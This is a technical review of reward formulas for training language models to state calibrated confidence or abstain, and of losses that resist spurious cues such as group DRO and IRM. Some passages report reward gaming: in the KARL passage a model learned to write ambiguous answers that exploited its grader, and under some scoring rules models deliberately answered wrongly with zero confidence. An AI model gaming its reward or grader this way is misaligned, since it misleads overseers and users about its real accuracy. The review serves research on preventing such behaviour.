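Abstention carried over fairly well to the science questions, even though training had covered only mathematics and general knowledge, but it carried over poorly to hard factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's score improved because it abstained more, but the shortfall hardly changed. A shortfall of 0.368 implies that only about 9% of its answers were right, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer everything. The model had learned to answer less often without learning to pick out the questions it could answer. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly come from missing facts, so controlling confidence helps less.

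### Applying the penalty after training

Che and colleagues propose a repair that removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), the threshold from Chow's rule. The training reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the model always has to answer, its probability of answering can't shrink and take the training signal with it.

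The weight α has to be above 1 so that right answers are rewarded heavily enough to remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Without the α term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores an average of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, while a model that deliberately gives wrong answers and reports zero confidence scores 1.

The share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. But Che and colleagues tested only one family of models on short factual questions, and they had chosen the mixture of questions to make collapse possible. They also calculated confidence from the model's internal signals, so they didn't test whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

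Some evidence also supports keeping abstention in training. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, whenever wrong answers were penalised, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher on competition mathematics than a model trained to state its confidence. Neither approach is clearly better in general. A developer who trains for abstention can at least watch for collapse by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

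Training for abstention also requires a reliable way to tell an abstention from an answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a language model graded responses as right, wrong or abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous responses. These escaped the error penalty because the grader could count them as right if they contained the correct answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The remedy was a simple program that first searched for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining responses to the grader.

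## Language models rewarded for accurate confidence

A model can learn from an error penalty when to answer, but a user may also want to know whether an answer has a 55% or a 95% chance of being right. Developers can have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it for the accuracy of that number. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

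Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score, so honesty about q pays best. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, its expected reward is

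0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) − 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.49.

If a model that is right 70% of the time states a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it would earn 0.7 on average whatever confidence it stated.

As in Che and colleagues' reward, the points for a right answer remove the incentive to be wrong on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while a model that has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence scores p² on average.

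### When being wrong on purpose pays

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule too, but it breaks this arrangement. If it replaces the Brier score, the honest model earns an average of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model does better by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate that this is true whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

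Damani and colleagues prove that a model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence only if, at every confidence level q, the penalty on a right answer exceeds the penalty on a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. The Brier score meets this condition because the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. The logarithmic score fails it because the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

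A bounded score can still fail if it has too much weight. If the Brier score is counted twice, an honest model's average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Some unbounded penalties, however, are harmless. One formula that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, but the average reward for honesty still rises with p.

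The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, with each formula and measured its accuracy on held-out questions. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which the researchers removed. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
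| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| q if right, q + ln(1 − q) if wrong | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

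Rewarding calibration alone drove accuracy to almost zero on every dataset, and models sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. With the double Brier score, the model lost about 15% of its right answers to easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and 54% of those to hard ones. This fits the theory, because the model's chance of being right is more often below 0.5 on hard questions. The smaller weight on the logarithmic score leaves an incentive to answer wrongly only where the chance of being right is below 1 in 203, and accuracy recovered completely. Even a formula that gives no incentive to answer wrongly doesn't guarantee that training will go well. With the one in the last row, the model lost 20 points on DeepMath.

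A flawed reward formula doesn't always do much harm. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. But when they trained on HotpotQA with the same reward, accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier score.

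Developers can also prevent collapse by keeping the calibration reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward to train a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Damani and colleagues got zero accuracy when they applied a Brier-only reward to a model's whole response, and 62.0% when they applied it only to the text after the answer.

### Testing confidence on new tasks

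For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained two sets of models from Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained. They trained one set on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and one of them from another third, so the models often had good reason for doubt. They trained the other set on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For both sets, they used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, which can erase an error penalty.

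The researchers compared RLCR with a correctness-only reward. They also trained a separate classifier, as large as the model, to judge the correctness-only model's answers. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by group size. A lower error is better, and zero is best. For each training set, the table shows results for the better of two classifiers. Results on new tasks are averages over six collections of questions for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

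| Training data | Method | Training task: accuracy | Training task: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness only + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
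| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness only + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| | RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The benefit carried over only partly to new tasks. After HotpotQA training, RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on the new tasks as on HotpotQA. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the result on HotpotQA. On the new tasks, RLCR's error was about half that of the correctness-only or untrained model. Training with the correctness-only reward worsened calibration on new tasks. A reward for abstaining helped somewhat, with an error of 0.35.

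The last row of the table shows a variant that first imitated 500 worked examples, with analyses of uncertainty written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It had the lowest calibration error on new tasks but lost about seven points of accuracy there. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space, presumably because every answer in training had been a number. With an added instruction not to do this, accuracy rose to 49.8% and calibration error rose to 0.21.

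### Better judgement or just lower confidence?

The correctness-only model stated a confidence of 85–100% on almost every question, so a model could reduce its calibration error on hard questions just by stating lower confidence on all of them. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA probably did this to some extent. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, it got 91% right but had a calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. Most of that error must be underconfidence, since a model that is right 91% of the time has little room to be overconfident.

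AUROC here measures how often a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, regardless of the overall level of confidence. On the new tasks, it averaged 0.50 for the model rewarded only for correctness, which is no better than guessing, and 0.68 for the RLCR model, so RLCR made the model better at judging which of its answers to trust.

Training on mathematics gave a weaker result, 0.60. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, the result was only 0.52, with a calibration error of 0.54. Models trained with error penalties had similar trouble on hard factual questions. Damani and colleagues also had the HotpotQA-trained model answer the same question several times. Outside HotpotQA, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 100%.

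### Why might accurate confidence carry over?

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might generalise better than a separate classifier. The model analyses its uncertainty in words before it states its confidence as a number. Its confidence must keep adapting during training as its answers improve. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on whatever the network computed for the answer.

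They tested the first idea by telling the trained model to skip the analysis, which raised its calibration error on new tasks from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis helps, but the reward matters more. Training a model without the analysis from the start would be a cleaner test, because this model had learned to judge its answers with the analysis.

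In the experiment that applied the reward only after the answer, the model finished training for correctness before its confidence was trained. Its calibration error on new tasks was 0.25, about the same as the classifier's, and its AUROC was 0.57, well below RLCR's. These results suggest that sharing a network is not enough, and that confidence benefits from being trained while the model is still changing. However, the finished model may also have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

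Training a separate confidence model on answers from many stages of the first model's training would help to separate the two explanations. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes such a model. On mathematics, it was better calibrated than models trained with confidence rewards and than a confidence model without that broader training. Both leads grew when the test moved to factual questions. So learning from the changing answers may matter more than using a single network to both answer and estimate confidence.

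There is also little evidence that models have a general internal confidence signal they could reuse on any subject. Damani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the correctness-only model's internal representation, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.53. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that such classifiers transferred inconsistently between domains such as factual recall and mathematics.

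### One reward for every error penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same reward in a different way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at ICLR 2026. They suppose that a user picks a confidence threshold t and sees the model's answer only if the model's stated confidence q is at least t. The reward is 1 for a right answer the user sees, −1 for a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for a withheld answer. Showing an answer therefore has a higher expected reward than withholding it exactly when the answer's chance of being right is above t.

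If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a right answer given with confidence q earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one earns −q², which are exactly RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for all possible error penalties at once. This may be why it works even though stating a different threshold in each prompt had failed.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with this reward and tested it on SimpleQA. The smoothed calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. They conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The AUROC partly supports this, but with 6% accuracy, an error of 0.46 means that the average stated confidence was still between 40% and 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error of 0.45, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.10.

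They also tried using the critic, a network that predicts the reward during training, to estimate confidence. On very hard mathematics problems, its calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic did worse than stated confidence, with an error of 0.67. A developer who chose between the two based on mathematics tests would have picked the worse one for factual questions.

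### Confidence stuck on a few numbers

RLCR also reduced calibration error on new tasks in other small models. Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. Their calibration errors on the new tasks were 0.20 and 0.17 with RLCR, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 with the correctness-only reward. But Qwen3-8B's error on HotpotQA itself was 0.23, much higher than the 0.03 in the original experiment.

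In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar weakness after training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on a different set of mathematics problems. On eight non-mathematical benchmarks, the model's calibration error was 0.31, better than the 0.47 before this training but still large. Its confidence also changed little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

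Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states. Before training, the three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. The update for each confidence value is proportional to

the probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average reward),

so a value that the model almost never states gets almost no encouragement, however good it would be. The same effect keeps a model silent once it has stopped answering. *CALIBER* (2026), which has models state a confidence before they reason, describes estimates that collapse to a handful of values early in training and never recover.

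Wang and colleagues broadened the range of confidence values with a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had the model attempt each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and 1 (if right) or 0 (if wrong). On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses for each target, having it imitate the reasoning only in the right responses.

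The warm-up lowered RLCR's calibration error on the non-mathematical benchmarks from 0.31 to 0.18 and slightly raised accuracy there. Across RLCR and four other confidence-training methods, the error ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without the warm-up and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. The confidence numbers the model habitually stated therefore mattered more for calibration on new tasks than the reward formula did. The methods still differed in how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.74.

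One of the four comes from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which argues that training accuracy and confidence together can't fix overconfidence without noticeably reducing accuracy. The comparison doesn't support this for RLCR. Without the warm-up, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 65.3%, compared with 64.2% for the correctness-only reward, and its calibration error on new tasks was about the same as that of the proposed alternative.

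### How many answers could a user accept?

Low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right, its calibration error is zero, but a user who can tolerate only 5% errors cannot use that confidence to choose which answers to accept.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, tested the RLCR models that Damani's team had released. They calculated the largest share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors to 5%. For the mathematics model, the share was 0.8% of mathematics answers, although about 73% were right. For the HotpotQA model, it was 34.7% on HotpotQA and 12.3% on new tasks. One reason for the low shares is that the models output round confidence scores, such as 0.8 or 0.9. Answers with the same score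 have to be accepted or rejected together, so a few too many errors in the top group rule out the whole group.

Their alternative, CARE, rewards the model's confidence in each answer according to how it compares with its confidence in several hundred others. It finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a given limit, then rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it. It also rewards the model for using many different confidence values. The acceptable share rose to 42.4% on mathematics, 74.7% on HotpotQA and 23.6% on new tasks. Removing the Brier score from CARE's reward made little difference.

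RLCR's formula gives a reward of 0 to any answer with zero confidence, right or wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, argues that such overlap between the rewards for right and wrong answers can make confidence collapse, and proposes a formula that always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's comparison, this formula raised the acceptable share on new tasks only from 12.3% to 14.8%.

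CARE's advantage on new tasks may depend on the model. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the smaller Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA, CARE raised the acceptable share on that dataset from zero to 58.2%. But on new tasks, the share was 5.0% with CARE and 7.8% with RLCR.

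## Weighted, worst-group and invariance losses on data with misleading cues

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned a cue that happened to work on its training data, such as the word-overlap shortcut in the BERT experiments or the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. Researchers have designed several losses to prevent this, and many have tested theirs on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures.

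*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training pictures, waterbirds nearly always appear against water and landbirds against land.

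| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right, but it would get all 240 in the two rare groups wrong. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the average loss, and it classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%. This is a subpopulation shift, so the training data contain every group.

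### Giving rare examples more weight

The textbook remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

how common such examples are in use ÷ how common they are in training.

If the four Waterbirds groups will be equally common in use, each training example is weighted by its group's share in use divided by its share in training. Each waterbird on land then gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.0117, or about 21, and each landbird on land gets 0.34. For any fixed model, the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss in use. Weather modellers sometimes weight extreme events for a similar reason.

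Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether such weights change what a network learns. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each, with 17 weightings from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

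The networks even agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different loss weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same loss weights but different random seeds. Each differently weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine seeds, which slightly raised their agreement, but any effect of the weights must have been small. Byrd and Lipton also tested the networks on photographs from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, which are neither cats nor dogs. Agreement there was 74% across weightings and 71% across seeds, so the weights did not determine behaviour on unfamiliar images either.

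The effect of the weights can take a long time to wear off. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted models needed more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four, so the weights may still affect their models.

Removing examples had a lasting effect, but weighting them differently did not. Networks trained on fewer dogs than cats classified more images as cats, and giving the remaining dogs more weight did not correct this.

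### Why the weights wear off

A theorem about linear classifiers explains this. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved it in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for data that a straight boundary can divide perfectly. On such data, gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

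Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect on the loss as including it three times. Copies of a point don't change which boundary is furthest from the nearest points, so the weights can't change which boundary training ends up with. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives this argument for whole-number weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides the formal account for weights in general.

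An example with one input shows the weights fading. Suppose the cat nearest the boundary is at 2 and the nearest dog is at 6. The classifier's score is s × (x − b), where b is the position of the boundary and s is a slope that sets how confident the classifier is. With an exponential loss, which is almost the same as the logistic loss for examples well on the right side, the total loss from these two animals is

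(weight on cat) × e^(−s(b − 2)) + (weight on dog) × e^(−s(6 − b)).

For a given slope, the loss is lowest when

b = 4 + ln(weight on cat ÷ weight on dog) ÷ 2s.

If the loss weights both animals equally, the boundary is at 4, halfway between them. If the loss weights the cat 256 times as heavily as the dog, the boundary is at 5.39 when the slope is 2, at 4.28 when it is 10, and at 4.03 when it is 100. Once both animals are on the correct side of the boundary, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the slope and the boundary moves back toward the middle.

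The drift is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the slope requires squaring the number of steps. Weights can therefore matter a great deal in a short training run.

Anything that stops the slope from growing should preserve the effect of the weights. An L2 penalty does this by adding a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't penalise large parameters and restored none of the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the L2 penalty then determines how much the weights matter, and developers have no principled way to set it. The formula for b has the same problem, because the shift depends on the slope as well as the weights.

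The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so it can't fully explain the behaviour of deep networks. Soudry and colleagues also warn that other training algorithms, such as Adam, have different implicit biases. But Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam too. In a larger network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 passes. This effect disappeared when they removed the normalisation, and they could only speculate about why.

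### Changing the shape of the loss

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, so the nearest examples eventually dominate and the effect of any fixed weight becomes negligible. They propose a loss that falls more gradually, in proportion to 1 ÷ distance or a power of it. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already shown that the widest-margin result fails for losses that fall this gradually.

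In the example with one cat and one dog, the loss is now

(weight on cat) ÷ s(b − 2) + (weight on dog) ÷ s(6 − b).

The slope s divides both terms equally, so it doesn't affect the best position for the boundary. With 256 times the weight on the cat, that position is 5.76 at every slope, and longer training doesn't undo the weighting.

For a simple linear problem with two clusters of examples, Wang and colleagues prove that the new loss can reduce the error on balanced test data to nearly zero. On the same problem, the widest-margin boundary has an error of at least one in eight if the imbalance is severe. The best weights are the cube of the textbook ones, so if one class is ten times as common as the other, each rare example should count a thousand times as much as each common one.

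They then trained deep networks until the networks fit every training example. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training data. The other was to tell blond from dark hair in a small part of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where very few of the blond people are men. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. "Exaggerated" weights are the textbook weights raised to a power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for CelebA.

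| Weights | CelebA: cross-entropy | CelebA: heavy-tailed loss | Cats and dogs: cross-entropy | Cats and dogs: heavy-tailed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Textbook | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Exaggerated | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Heavier weights helped on both tasks with the heavy-tailed loss, as the theory predicts, but gave no benefit with cross-entropy. The shape of the loss therefore changes how a network generalises even when every version fits all its training examples.

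But simpler remedies worked at least as well on CelebA. Cross-entropy with textbook weights reached 84.9% when Wang and colleagues stopped training early, higher than anything in the table. Discarding photographs until all the groups were the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best version of the weighted heavy-tailed loss. The 72.1% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points, because the smallest group had only 33 photographs and the balanced training sets were therefore tiny.

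### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Fixed weights require a guess about how common each group will be. Sagawa and colleagues avoid the guess with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for the model that minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss on the training examples in group g).

The loss on any mixture of the groups is an average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss whatever the proportions of the groups. The algorithm adjusts a weight for each group throughout training, raising the weights fastest for the groups with the highest loss.

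Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with training on the average loss, using Waterbirds, the full CelebA training set, and MNLI, the sentence pairs from the BERT experiments. In MNLI, the misleading cue is a word such as "never", which usually appears in pairs labeled as contradictions. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, first for the average loss and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
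|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MNLI, though it helped on Waterbirds. This is because large networks can fit every training example. When they do, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both close to zero, so it makes little difference which one is minimized. The networks got at least 99% of the training examples right even in the worst group, but they failed on new examples from that group, which neither objective measures.

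On Waterbirds, an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual one kept the networks from fitting all the training data, so the objective determined which examples they got wrong. The network trained on the average loss did poorly on the rarest birds and got only 35.7% of its worst training group right. Group DRO got 97.5% of its worst training group right, and most of that accuracy carried over to test pictures. Stopping after a single pass through the images had a similar effect. On the rare groups, the strong penalty made group DRO much better and the average loss much worse, while average accuracy changed by only a few points.

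Even then, models generalized less well on small groups than on large ones. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. This adds more to the loss of small groups, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

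Much of the benefit on images came simply from giving rare groups more weight in training. In a further comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the L2 penalty and stopping time separately for each objective. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for the average loss, 88.0% when training drew equally from all the groups, and 91.4% for group DRO. On MNLI, however, equal sampling gave only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for the average loss and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling seems to have given the rare group too much weight there and reduced accuracy on the others.

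Group DRO depends on someone knowing the misleading cue in advance and labelling the training examples by it, though the labels needn't be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with training on the average loss. A cue that nobody suspected would be harder to handle. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues also used a balanced validation set to choose the settings, and they expect the choice to be noisier without one.

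### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained with the average loss can learn to recognise the birds even when its worst-group accuracy is poor, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network only on typical pictures, with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. On the ordinary pictures, the network had given too much weight to the background.

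They therefore trained a network on the average loss as usual, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The table compares worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, the model has to recognise toxic online comments, and the misleading cue is the mention of a demographic group such as Muslims or women.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
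|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four, with a small fraction of the computation. But the two methods used different information. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set and uses the validation examples only for tuning. The new last layer learns directly from the validation examples, which for Waterbirds are balanced between backgrounds and so contain a much higher proportion of the rare pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have such examples should train on them.

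Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Izmailov and others, which found that the features learned with the average loss were highly competitive with those learned with group DRO. On these benchmarks, a worst-group loss may therefore mostly change how the network uses its features rather than which features it learns.

Training a new last layer does not always fix a network's reliance on misleading cues. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without that advantage, using pairs of images in which a handwritten 0 or 1 appeared above a harder image that determined the answer. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on pairs where it predicted the wrong answer. A new last layer restored high accuracy if the harder image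 was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

Large ImageNet networks tend to classify images by texture, and retraining the last layer of one also did little to change this. When texture and shape conflicted, the original network classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on features from every layer.

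### Penalising cues that change between environments

When nobody has labelled the misleading cue, differences between data sources can help identify it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows photographed mostly on green pasture and camels photographed mostly in deserts. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and cows does not. A loss that took account of this difference would favour shape. The usual practice of shuffling the photographs together destroys this information.

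A small example from the paper shows why neither an average nor a worst-case loss is enough. A first measurement X₁ influences the outcome Y, and Y influences a second measurement X₂. The amount of noise differs between two training environments, which have noise variances of 10 and 20. The best predictions of Y in each are

0.09 × X₁ + 0.91 × X₂ and 0.05 × X₁ + 0.95 × X₂.

Both rely almost entirely on X₂, because it is a close copy of Y. If something later sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the first formula predicts about 909,000. The rule "predict X₁" is less accurate in training but still works when X₂ is changed, and it is the only regression whose coefficients are the same in both environments. Minimising the loss in the worse environment doesn't find this rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that doing so amounts to minimising some weighted average of the two losses, and minimising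 any such average gives a rule that relies on X₂.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss. It minimises the sum, over the training environments, of

average loss + λ × (rate at which that loss changes as the outputs are scaled up)².

If scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the model isn't the best one for that environment, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

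Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how to make them. The model must predict whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour therefore averages 85% accuracy in training and gets 10% in the test, while one that recognises every digit by shape alone gets 75% in both.

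Worst-case training over the two environments would not help here, since colour gives 80% accuracy even in the worse one. The IRM penalty does distinguish the cues. A colour classifier with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. With cross-entropy, its loss changes at a rate of 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, for a total penalty of 0.015 × λ. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its loss over both environments totals 1.12, compared with 0.85 for colour. So λ has to be about 20 before shape has the lower combined loss and penalty, and a developer who chose a much smaller value would see no benefit.

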